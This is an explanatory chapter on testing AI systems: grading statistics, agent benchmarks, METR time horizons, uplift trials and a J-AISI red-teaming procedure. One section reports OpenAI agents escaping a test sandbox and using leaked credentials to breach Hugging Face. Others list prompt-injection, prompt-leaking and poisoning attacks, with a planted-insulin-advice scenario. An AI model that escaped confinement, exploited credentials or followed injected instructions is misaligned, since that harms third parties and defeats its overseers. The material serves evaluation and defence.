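Suppliers' reports of zero or near-zero rates need the same scrutiny. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares near-zero results published by large developers. OpenAI's came from repeated runs of a single task, while Anthropic's counted tasks that each allowed 30 attempts. A reported "0%" can't be used to calculate a bound on the true rate if the number of trials is missing, and it may be a small number rounded down.

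### When the grader makes mistakes

So far we have assumed that the 160 answers marked correct really were correct. If a model graded them, its mistakes affect the score in a predictable way. Suppose the hospital's automatic grader marks 95% of right answers as correct, but also 30% of wrong ones. An assistant with a true accuracy of 80% would then score 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30, or 82%.

The error is larger elsewhere on the scale. With this grader, a true accuracy of 60% would appear as 69%, and 95% would appear as about 92%, so a real gap of 35 points between a weak assistant and a strong one would shrink to about 23.

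Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, reverse the calculation with a formula that statisticians developed in 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

corrected accuracy = (s + b − 1) / (a + b − 1)

Here s is the grader's score, a is the share of right answers it passes and b is the share of wrong answers it fails. For the hospital, (0.82 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) gives 0.80. This method suits the hospital because the policy owners added wrong answers to the sample they marked. The added answers would distort a plain comparison of pass rates, but they don't bias a or b if they resemble the assistant's real mistakes.

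The correction adds uncertainty, because a and b are estimates too. If the policy owners estimated them from 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, Lee and colleagues' method gives an interval of about 68% to 93%, more than twice as wide as with perfect grading. If they had instead marked 100 randomly chosen test answers by hand, the margin would have been about 8 points either way. With a grader this poor, grading thousands more answers automatically would not give a smaller margin than that. Automatic grading saves work when the grader is accurate and the test is large, but the hospital's final test is small enough to mark by hand.

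Comparing two systems with an imperfect grader is riskier, because the grader may make different mistakes on each. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems have the same true rate of 50%, and the grader is 80% accurate on both. The systems score 60% and 46% because the grader wrongly passes more answers from one and wrongly fails more from the other.

Testers can make this worse by checking the grader on one system's answers and applying the same correction to the other. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, did this with two models' answers to biology questions. After the correction, the worse model appeared to be better, with high confidence. It is safer to have people mark a sample of each system's answers and calculate a and b separately for each system.

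### NIST's two kinds of accuracy

The right margin of error also depends on what the score is supposed to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark, from *generalised accuracy*, which is performance on all the questions that could have been in it.

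Two extreme cases show the difference. Suppose the hospital's assistant always gets the same 160 questions right and the same 40 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is 80%, with no uncertainty. Its generalised accuracy still has a margin of 5.5 points, because another 200 questions might be easier or harder. Running the test again would not reduce that margin. Suppose instead that the assistant has an 80% chance of getting each question right. Running the test five times gives 1,000 independent answers and cuts the margin for both kinds of accuracy to about 2.5 points. Real assistants fall somewhere between these cases, so repeated runs reduce the uncertainty only up to a point.

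Keller and colleagues propose analysing results with a generalised linear mixed model, a standard method in other sciences. It estimates how able each AI model is and how hard each question is at the same time, from all the answers together. In its simplest general form, it looks like this:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability of the AI model + easiness of the question

Here p is the chance of a right answer, and the logarithm converts it to a scale without limits at 0% and 100%. A typical question has an easiness of zero, and the method assumes that easiness follows a bell curve across questions. An AI model with an ability of 1.4 would have an 80% chance on a typical question, 97% on one with an easiness of 2, and 35% on one with an easiness of −2.

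NIST's summary, *New Report*, describes tests of 22 frontier models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (advanced science), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). The different methods produced similar accuracy estimates, but the widths of their intervals differed.

| Method | For benchmark accuracy | For generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average and standard error | Intervals wider than necessary | Valid intervals, but the widest of the three |
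| Average that accounts for several runs per question | Valid and much narrower | Valid and somewhat narrower |
| Mixed model | Not part of the comparison | Narrowest, if its extra assumptions hold |

Some pairs of AI models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. In such cases, a developer can say that its model did better on GPQA-Diamond, but the result doesn't establish that the model is better at similar questions in general.

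The mixed model also gives information about the questions. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the AI models. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of AI models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks, reading tables and judging logical arguments. On the table task, they answered any one question more consistently and their results varied mainly between questions, so a deployer could work around those failures more easily.

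The simple method is enough for the hospital. It is testing one or two systems and wants to know how they will perform on future questions rather than on these 200, and NIST found the simple intervals valid for that purpose. The hospital should use the Wilson interval for small sets or extreme scores, and account for groups of related questions. A mixed model is worth the extra work for an institute that runs many AI models on the same questions, wants to find faulty questions or needs narrower intervals, and has a statistician who can check the assumptions.

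None of these methods can correct for unrepresentative questions. If the policy owners wrote all 200 questions, the interval applies only to the kind of questions they write. The 60 staff in the pilot will type shorter and stranger questions, so a random sample of those would be a better basis for the final test.

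## How are AI agents, and people working with AI, tested?

The tests described so far mostly consist of asking a model a question and marking the reply. An agent's actions matter more than its reply. Suppose the hospital wants to let its assistant swap shifts, which the first release can't do. (As before, all figures about the hospital are invented.) A nurse asks to move from Tuesday night to Thursday night, and the agent replies that it has made the change. It might send the same reply after changing the wrong shift or changing nothing, so somebody has to check the rota.

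Mistakes also accumulate over a long task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will score 99% on a test of separate steps, but it will complete a 30-step task correctly only about 74% of the time, unless it notices and corrects its errors.

To find out whether a model helps people do a task, testers have to compare people who do it with the model and people who do it without. A quiz given only to the model isn't enough, because even if the model can answer correctly, a user may ask the wrong question or lack the manual skill to act on a good reply.

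### The parts of an agent test

An agent test has five parts, and a change to any of them can change the score.

The first is the task, including the agent's starting situation. One of the hospital's tasks might be a simple swap between two nurses with the same qualifications. Another might be a request the agent should turn down because no qualified nurse is free.

The agent also needs tools, such as a way to search and edit the rota. If the search tool in the test works only by name and the real one also works by ward, the test will understate what the agent can do. An outside service that fails or limits requests during the test has the same effect.

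The scaffold that connects the model to its tools also affects the score, so the hospital should test the model with the scaffold it will use. A developer looking for the upper limit of a model's ability should try several scaffolds.

The agent works in an environment, usually an isolated computer or a copy of the real system. Testers should restore the environment to its original state before every attempt, so that no attempt starts with changes left by an earlier one. In KernelBench, a test of writing code for graphics chips, the correct answers stayed in the chip's memory, where agents could read them.

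Finally, a scoring program compares the end state with the one the testers wanted. It should accept every good outcome, so if either of two nurses could cover the shift, it should pass both solutions. It should also check that the rest of the rota is unchanged.

### Errors in well-known agent tests

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, turned advice of this kind into a checklist with two main conditions. A test has *task validity* if agents with the ability in question can complete the task and other agents can't. It has *outcome validity* if the scoring program passes the completed tasks and no others. They checked ten popular benchmarks and found flaws in task validity in seven, in outcome validity in seven, and in the reporting of results in all ten.

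| Benchmark | What the agent does | Error | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | Handles customers' requests | An empty reply counts as success when the request is impossible | An agent that does nothing scores 38%, more than one built on GPT-4o |
| SWE-Lancer | Does software jobs | An agent can pass without doing the work | A possible score of 100% with no job finished |
| KernelBench | Writes code for graphics chips | The automatic checks try too few kinds of input | Scores 31 percentage points too high |
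| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs software faults | The tests miss some wrong repairs | 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions are wrong |
| WebArena | Uses websites | The program compares text too crudely | Scores 5.2% too high |

The easiest check is to score an agent that does nothing. If the hospital writes 40 tasks and 12 of them are requests the agent should refuse, an agent that never changes the rota will score 30%. The hospital should report scores separately for requests the agent should carry out and requests it should refuse, and count a refusal as correct only if the agent gives the right reason. It should also have a person complete every task once to show that the task is possible.

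Odd patterns in a first trial are also worth investigating. If an agent fails the easy tasks, those tasks may be impossible, and if it passes only the hard ones, it may have found a shortcut. When Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to CVE-Bench, a hacking test, they reduced its overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

### METR's time horizons

A score of 60% means little to someone who doesn't know how hard the tasks are. METR therefore expresses an agent's ability as a length of time. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in skilled human working time, at which the agent succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

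1. Collect self-contained tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. Pay skilled people to do the tasks as fast as they can, and take the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. Where there is no reliable time, use an expert's estimate.
3. Choose a scaffold and fix any technical faults on a small, separate set of tasks.
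4. Run the agent six times on each of the main tasks, with limits on tokens and time, and have people review runs that look like cheating.
5. Fit a curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length, and find the length at which it crosses 50%.

The curve has this form:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the time horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and b is 0.6, the agent has a 50% chance of success on a four-hour task, 77% on a one-hour task and 23% on a 16-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is only about 48 minutes. The hospital couldn't use an agent that gets half its swaps wrong, so the 50% time horizon is better for following progress than for deciding what to deploy.

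In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the 27-hour figure doesn't mean that they work alone for 27 hours. METR's human testers also start without any background, which makes them comparable to a new employee or a contractor. Someone who already knows the project would often be much quicker.

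### Why time horizons are getting harder to measure

METR's researchers have found the strongest models increasingly hard to measure, partly because they pass most of the tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated time horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable with the tasks it had.

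Longer tasks help, but they take a lot of work to prepare. Timing two specialists on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 long ones. The choice of tasks also affects the results. Using the new set shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89.

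The results for strong models also depend more on the statistical modelling. According to METR (2026), correcting one modelling mistake in March lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on those of earlier models.

Agents still do badly at some work that is hard to score automatically. METR has added tasks that call for judgement, such as designing a new evaluation. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Kinniment and colleagues find, however, that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks.

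Two outside analyses of the method suggest that the general pace of improvement is more trustworthy than the figure for any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were off by as much as people differ from one another. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

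A long horizon also doesn't guarantee that a model can do a particular organisation's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for its employees, not even the two that lead its general capabilities index.

### Reliability

An agent that edits the rota has to do it correctly every time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes four aspects of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and defines twelve measures for them. This Princeton work, mentioned earlier, now covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026.

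| Aspect | How they tested it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times and compared results, actions and costs | Results varied a lot in every model; agents chose similar actions but in different orders |
| Robustness | Reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed data formats | Most models coped with failing tools and new formats; many did worse after a simple rewording |
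| Predictability | Compared the agent's stated confidence with its success | Recent models' confidence is closer to their accuracy, but on one benchmark it is no better at separating successes from failures |
| Safety | Counted broken rules and weighted them by severity | Recent models break fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds are the most common violation |

To measure how consistent an agent's results are, they calculate (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeed, and average it over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in all five runs of a task scores 1, while four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because the agent is perfectly consistent, so the measure is meaningful only alongside accuracy.

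The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations, which ranges from 0.25 (minor) to 1 (severe). An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that commits a severe violation in 1% of tasks. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare disasters. The two agents' equal scores show that the safety score can hide them too, so the hospital should count severe violations separately.

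Adding newer models didn't change the earlier finding that reliability lags behind accuracy. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for a general assistant. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. An upgrade could therefore make the hospital's agent more capable without making it more reliable.

The evidence is fairly narrow. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. They used a language model to judge violations. They also used only one scaffold for each benchmark, and another scaffold might give different results.

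The practical advice doesn't depend on the exact scores. An organisation can set minimum levels of consistency and safety that an agent must reach before it leaves the pilot, and raise them as the agent gets more freedom. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be useful if a ward manager approves each shift swap, but it shouldn't change the rota on its own.

### Keeping the agent inside the test

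An agent can do real damage during a test, especially if the testers have switched off safeguards to see what it can do. In July 2026, OpenAI models that were taking a hacking test got out of the test environment and onto the internet. They then broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes the environment as a sandbox, an isolated computer for each run. Some agents needed software packages, so OpenAI let them fetch these from an internal server instead of the internet. That server became the way out. Agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in it, found login credentials that other people had left exposed online, and used them against Hugging Face, where they expected to find material related to their test tasks. (A later section discusses why agents look for answers in this way.)

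There had been warnings for weeks:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training left notes for one another on the package server, and some reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run |
| 5–6 July | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the server. OpenAI took it offline and blocked the paths known to be vulnerable |
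| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed |
| 8 July | Agents began using a different flaw to get out |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detected suspicious activity, connected it to the break-in and informed Hugging Face |

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that a day before the announcement, OpenAI had described pausing a different pre-release model after it left a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation and argued that no company working alone and in secret will solve AI safety.

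Several things failed together. The agents could reach a service that was connected to the outside, and many runs shared the same credentials for it. Incident responders didn't know how much the agents were communicating. The July repair dealt with the flaws OpenAI had found, but the server still connected the agents to the outside. OpenAI concludes that security controls must be robust and independent of one another. It also believes that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe, which suggests that testers who remove a model's safeguards should add monitoring around it.

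In one of the May episodes, the agent couldn't complete its task because it needed files from the internet and had no internet access. It tried to attack the package server to get them. An impossible task can therefore cause a security problem as well as a misleading score.

The hospital's agent is unlikely to break into another company. It could more easily edit the live rota by mistake during a test. The same precautions help with both:

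- Use a copy of the rota with invented staff, on a computer with no connection to the live rota, email or the internet.
- If the agent needs an outside service, allow only the requests it needs and treat the service as a possible way out.
- Give each run its own credentials, which expire afterwards and work nowhere else.
- Keep the activity log where the agent can't change it.
- Name a person who can stop the test, and agree beforehand that any attempt to reach something outside will stop it. Restart only when somebody has explained what happened.

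### How an uplift study works

Even a perfect agent test would not show how much a model helps a person, so researchers measure this with an experiment called an uplift study. They recruit people who resemble the users they are concerned about and randomly assign them to two groups. Both groups get the same task, the same amount of time and ordinary internet access, but only one gets the model. The difference in their results is the uplift.

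The comparison group needs internet access so that researchers can measure what the model adds. If that group had no help at all, the measured benefit would include everything people could have found with a search engine. Random assignment matters because people's expertise can affect the result more than the model does, as in the RAND study of attack planning. If volunteers chose their own group and the experts all chose the model, the model would appear to help even if it did nothing.

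Researchers should also choose the main outcome in advance, because otherwise they might measure ten things and report only the one that came out well. The people who assess the results should not know which group each result came from.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind on laboratory work with possible dangerous uses. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They had safety training but no scientific instructions, and they had to work out which materials they needed.

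The researchers assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. Both groups could use search engines, Wikipedia and YouTube. The AI group could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using such models before being assigned to a group.

| Outcome | AI group | Internet group | P value |
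|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks (the main outcome) | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) | 0.759 |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| The same, among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The P value is the chance of a result at least this favourable to the AI group if the models made no difference. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05, and only the last row has one. That row deserves less weight because it excludes people who dropped out, and the groups may have lost different kinds of people.

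Other results point to a modest benefit. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored, and finished the cell culture task about six days earlier. After seeing the low completion rates, the researchers also devised an analysis that combined all the tasks. They estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, but the 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have had no effect or even reduced success.

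The models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often suggested wrong genetic sequences and materials for another task. Both the AI group and the internet group named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to see the models as less helpful, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

### What a null result can mean

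The main outcome is weak evidence that AI doesn't help novices, because only nine people completed the core tasks and chance had a large influence. By the usual formula, a trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the model raises completion from 6.6% to about 22%. To have the same chance of detecting a doubling, the researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group. A measure on which more people register some success, such as the number of steps completed, would be a better choice.

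The trial tested models available in mid-2025, and their developers had released stronger ones by the time the paper appeared in February 2026. METR's figures for software don't measure how much better models have become at guiding laboratory work, but they make it unsafe to assume that the trial's result still holds. Users may also have become better at getting useful answers from models.

Testing people on tasks they can do on a computer avoids the cost of a laboratory, but it can't show whether anyone could do the work by hand. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), researchers recruited ten people without a scientific background for written and multiple-choice tasks, and 47 with a technical background for coding and agent tasks.

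Another option is to compare two models. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. METR randomly assigned them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design measures the gain from a newer model, but it can't measure the total benefit of AI because no group works without it.

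### When to run your own study

Most organisations should start with published studies. The laboratory trial offered 153 people 39 four-hour sessions each, nearly 24,000 hours in total, and its main result was still inconclusive. A small company that repeated it with 20 people would learn almost nothing. It would do better to check whether the participants, task and model in a published study resemble its own, and to treat an old null result as out of date if the model tested was much weaker than current ones.

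No published study can show whether the hospital's own staff find the right policy more often with the assistant, but the hospital can test this with a small experiment during the pilot. Each of the 60 staff looks up 20 policies, randomly assigned so that they use the assistant for ten and not for the other ten. The policy owners mark the answers without knowing how the staff found them. Comparing each person's results with and without the assistant removes most of the effect of differences in experience, so 60 people can give a useful result. When working without the assistant, staff should use whatever they use now, including the hospital's existing search page and asking a colleague.

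## How is a red-teaming exercise run?

J-AISI divides a red-teaming exercise into 15 steps. Steps 1 to 5 cover planning and preparation, and steps 6 to 10 cover the attacks. Steps 11 to 15, discussed in a later section, cover analysis, reporting, repair and retesting.

| Step | What people do | What they produce |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Decide | The manager responsible for the system, or the security department, proposes the exercise and executives approve it | An approved proposal with purpose, target, schedule and cost |
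| 2. Find people and money | The manager assigns staff, obtains tools and hires outsiders if the organisation lacks the skills | A named team and any contracts |
| 3. Plan | The team studies the system's parts, uses and existing defences, and decides what to attack | A plan and a schedule |
| 4. Prepare | The team obtains accounts, access rights and logs, and warns anyone the attacks might affect | A working test environment |
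| 5. Prepare for emergencies | The team and the manager agree whom to call and when to stop | A contact list and stopping rules |
| 6. Develop risk scenarios | Attackers, engineers, subject experts and risk managers work out what could go wrong | A ranked list of risks |
| 7. Develop attack scenarios | The attack planner works out how somebody could bring each risk about | A plan of attack for each chosen risk |
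| 8. Attack | The attack planner tries single prompts, writes exact procedures and then attacks the whole system | Procedures and results |
| 9. Keep records | The team saves inputs, outputs and screenshots as it works | Evidence that others can check |
| 10. Close down | The team announces the end, and IT staff delete temporary accounts and restore any defences they relaxed | The system in its original state |

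The order is flexible. If a workshop in step 6 reveals a part of the system that nobody considered in step 3, the team goes back to step 3.

### Who takes part

In J-AISI's guidance, a red team has two main roles. The *attack planner* designs and carries out the attacks, and needs to know AI and ordinary computer security. The planner must be independent of the manager responsible for the system, so that nobody checks their own work. The *AI system expert* may be a data scientist or someone who knows the field in which people will use the system. For healthcare, J-AISI suggests doctors, pharmacists, nurses and lawyers who know medical law.

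The team needs this mixture because each specialist misses things that another would notice. A security specialist might think of planting a false document in the hospital's files, which might never occur to a pharmacist, but might need the pharmacist to recognise a wrong dose of insulin that looks plausible.

Deep knowledge of AI may matter less in red teaming than one would expect. Ofcom reports that Snap, a social media company, paid outside hackers for each flaw they found in its AI features. One of Snap's safety staff was surprised that many of the hackers knew little about AI but still got past the filters through creativity and persistence.

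*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) explains how OpenAI chooses outside testers. OpenAI starts with the questions it can't yet answer about a model. It prioritised natural sciences, cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour for GPT-4, but was more concerned with misinformation and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3. The best mix of testers may also include people who differ in age, gender, education, location and language. J-AISI mentions outside testers mainly as a way to fill skill gaps, while Ahmad and colleagues also value their independence, which makes the results easier to trust.

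Running the attacks can be less than half the work of a red-teaming exercise, and a company also needs to budget for people to interpret the results. Ofcom estimates the cost of a fictional example in which a large social media company tests a chatbot for content that promotes eating disorders. The exercise takes 12 people a total of 143 working days: 43 for planning, 55 for running the attacks, 30 for analysis and 15 for the report.

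Large developers may spend more. According to Ofcom, OpenAI reportedly paid 50 experts about $100 an hour to test GPT-4 for 10 to 40 hours each, a total of $50,000 to $200,000 in fees alone.

### Looking after the testers

People who test for violent or sexual content have to look at some of it. Ahmad and colleagues warn that this work, and the need to think like an attacker, can cause psychological harm, especially to people from marginalised groups. They recommend informed consent, fair pay and mental-health support. Ofcom adds that Snap's testing platform blurred harmful images until the tester chose to see them, and that Anthropic gave its testers an online space to talk to one another.

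Limiting red teamers' hours also makes the results more accurate. One of Ofcom's interviewees said red teamers often reach a "saturation point" after 20 hours of reviewing content.

None of the 15 steps in J-AISI's procedure covers tester welfare, perhaps because the procedure grew out of computer security, where testers see distressing material less often. An organisation that follows the procedure should add welfare to step 2, since testers can only give meaningful consent before they start.

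The law forbids some tests. In the UK it is a crime to make or possess child sexual abuse material, so a company can't check directly whether its model produces any. Ofcom recommends that companies get legal advice if they are unsure what they may do.

The hospital's testers are more likely to see something private, such as a colleague's disciplinary record. The hospital can fill the test copy of the personnel folder with invented records, so that a clerk who gets in learns nothing about real colleagues.

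### What the testers know and where they attack

In a *black-box* test, the testers know nothing about the system's internal workings. In a *white-box* test they know its design in detail, and in a *grey-box* test they know part of it. A black-box test most closely matches the position of an outside attacker. A white-box test is usually the better use of limited time, because the testers can design attacks for the system's defences instead of spending days discovering them.

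J-AISI recommends making this choice separately for each part of the system. The hospital's supplier won't reveal how its model works, so the testers have to treat it as a black box. The hospital can still show them its own instructions, filter and access rule.

Ahmad and colleagues are more concerned with which version of a model the testers get.

| Version | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
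| Before release, no safeguards | Shows new abilities early | May be hard to use and doesn't represent the final product |
| Before release, some safeguards | Shows whether the model refuses when it should | Still less protected than the final product |
| Before release, all safeguards | Tests most of the protections together | May lack the monitoring and enforcement of the live service |
| After release | Tests exactly what users get | Users already have it when the testers find the flaws |

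How much testers know about the model and which version they test are separate choices, so the plan should record both. For example, a tester could know nothing about a model that has no safeguards, or everything about a finished product.

The team must also choose whether to attack the live system or a copy. Attacks on a live system can slow it down for real users, set off alarms or, if the system learns from its users, make its behaviour worse. Using a copy avoids these problems, but J-AISI warns that its results may differ from those of the live system. The hospital should use a copy with the same settings, then check the live assistant to confirm that the settings match.

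### Permission and emergencies

An organisation can't give permission to attack something it doesn't own. J-AISI tells teams to comply with the terms of any outside service and to avoid attacks that would overload it. Ofcom notes that some model developers prohibit outside red teaming and may suspend the accounts of people who try it. If the supplier suspended the hospital's account during the pilot, 60 staff would lose their assistant. The hospital should get the supplier's written permission and use a separate account for the tests.

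Hired testers need a contract. J-AISI advises that it cover confidential information and security measures, forbid subcontracting and allow audits where necessary. The contract can also settle who is liable if the exercise causes damage. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes criteria that the hospital can use to judge companies that sell red teaming.

Before the attacks start, everybody involved should know whom to call if something breaks. J-AISI recommends that the team agree in advance on the likely damage, how to repair it, and when to stop or continue. If the team finds a serious and urgent flaw, it should report it immediately instead of waiting for the final report.

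J-AISI suggests asking colleagues to temporarily switch off or ignore some security alerts, because the test attacks can trigger many of them. This is risky because, as J-AISI points out, a real attacker could strike during the exercise. J-AISI also wants the team to report whether the system's operators noticed the successful attacks, and operators are likely to miss many of them with the alerts off. It would be safer to leave the alerts on and label the test accounts, so that staff can tell test attacks from real ones.

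### From a risk to a repeatable procedure

A *risk scenario* describes what could go wrong and how much damage it would do. The attack planner starts by listing weak points. Engineers then judge how feasible each attack is, and managers and risk specialists judge the harm. This process applies the threat modelling described earlier to one system. J-AISI wants the scenarios, taken together, to cover toxic output, misinformation, fairness, high-risk or unintended use, privacy, security and robustness.

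J-AISI offers an example grid for ranking the scenarios. Each scenario gets 1 to 3 points for feasibility and 1 to 3 for impact. A total of 5 or 6 is high, 3 or 4 is medium, and 2 is low. An attack that anyone could carry out with common tools gets 3 points for feasibility, and a direct leak of confidential information gets 3 for impact.

The hospital should change this grid before using it. The grid's examples of impact concern systems, data and business, so an injury to one patient might count only as a limited effect on specific users, which is worth two points. Because the scores are added, a disaster that is hard to cause also gets the same total, 4, as a nuisance that anyone can cause. The hospital could put any injury to a patient in the top level of impact and test every scenario that reaches that level.

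J-AISI tried the method on a chatbot that answers questions from a company's internal documents. Its seven risk scenarios included malicious prompts, false data in the document store, an overloaded system and an administrator who uploads a confidential file by mistake. The team left out another scenario, in which users could open documents they had no right to see, because the test environment didn't manage access rights. It also gave fairness and high-risk use a low priority. A hospital that copied these choices would not test who can open personnel files or how the chatbot answers questions about blood results, so it should use the method to choose its own scenarios.

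An *attack scenario* describes how somebody could bring the risk about, including where they start and which kinds of attack they combine. These are the main kinds:

| Kind of attack | What the attacker does | What it threatens |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | Types instructions meant to override the system's own | Limits on what the system may reveal or do |
| Indirect prompt injection | Hides instructions in a document or web page that the system reads | The answers other people get |
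| Prompt leaking | Extracts the system's standing instructions | Any secrets in them; they also help with later attacks |
| Poisoning | Corrupts the data a model learns from | The model's behaviour for everyone |
| Evasion | Alters an input, such as an image, so that the model misreads it | Accuracy |
| Model extraction | Copies a model by studying many of its answers | The developer's investment |
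| Membership inference and model inversion | Works out what the training data contained | The privacy of people in that data |
| Denial of service | Overloads the system | Availability and running costs |

The hospital didn't train its model, so poisoned training data, model extraction and the privacy of the training data are mainly its supplier's concern. The hospital has to test both kinds of prompt injection itself, because their effects depend on its documents and access rules.

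J-AISI breaks an attack scenario into three checks. The first is whether the harmful input can reach the model, either through the chat window or through a document. The second is whether the model then produces the harmful output. The third is whether that output gets past any remaining filters and does damage. Separating the checks helps with repairs by showing which defence failed.

A *procedure* turns the attack scenario into exact instructions. The attack planner works backwards from the damage to the output that would cause it, and from there to the input. For the hospital, one risk could develop like this:

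1. **Risk scenario:** Somebody with permission to upload documents plants false advice about insulin, and a nurse follows it.
2. **Attack scenario:** On the test copy, one staff account uploads the document and another asks about insulin. The testers check whether the search tool fetches the document, whether the model repeats the advice, and whether the advice appears on the nurse's screen.
3. **Procedure:** Load the recorded version of the system. Upload the numbered test file from account A. From account B, ask five agreed questions ten times each. Save every fetched passage and every answer, then delete the file.

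A different tester could repeat the procedure months later to check whether a fix worked. The procedure includes ten repetitions because models' answers vary. J-AISI advises setting the number of attempts and the definition of success beforehand.

### Why single prompts come first

In step 8, the team first sends individual prompts to the model, without any particular scenario in mind, to find out which known kinds of attack work on it. It then uses the results to write the procedures, and finally carries them out against the whole system.

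This order saves work because many attacks begin the same way. An attacker who wants a list of salaries and one who wants to shut down a server may both start by getting the model to ignore its standing instructions. The team can test that step once instead of for every scenario.

The whole-system test is still necessary, because an attack that works on the model may do no harm in practice. A filter might catch the answer, or the model might have no access to anything valuable. The search tool can also expose a restricted folder to everyone, even if the model resists every prompt.

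Microsoft's red team puts more emphasis on the whole system. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) recommend starting from possible real-world harms and working back to how an attacker could cause them. They warn that attacks designed for a model alone may not work on the finished product. In one operation, they extracted private user data by combining several weaknesses in a product, an attack that testing the model alone could not have revealed.

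J-AISI also writes its risk scenarios before it tests any prompts, so in practice the two approaches differ mainly in how long they spend on general prompts. Microsoft's experience suggests keeping this part short and leaving out attacks that don't suit the model. For example, a small model can't read the unusual encodings that some attacks use, so trying those attacks on it would waste time.

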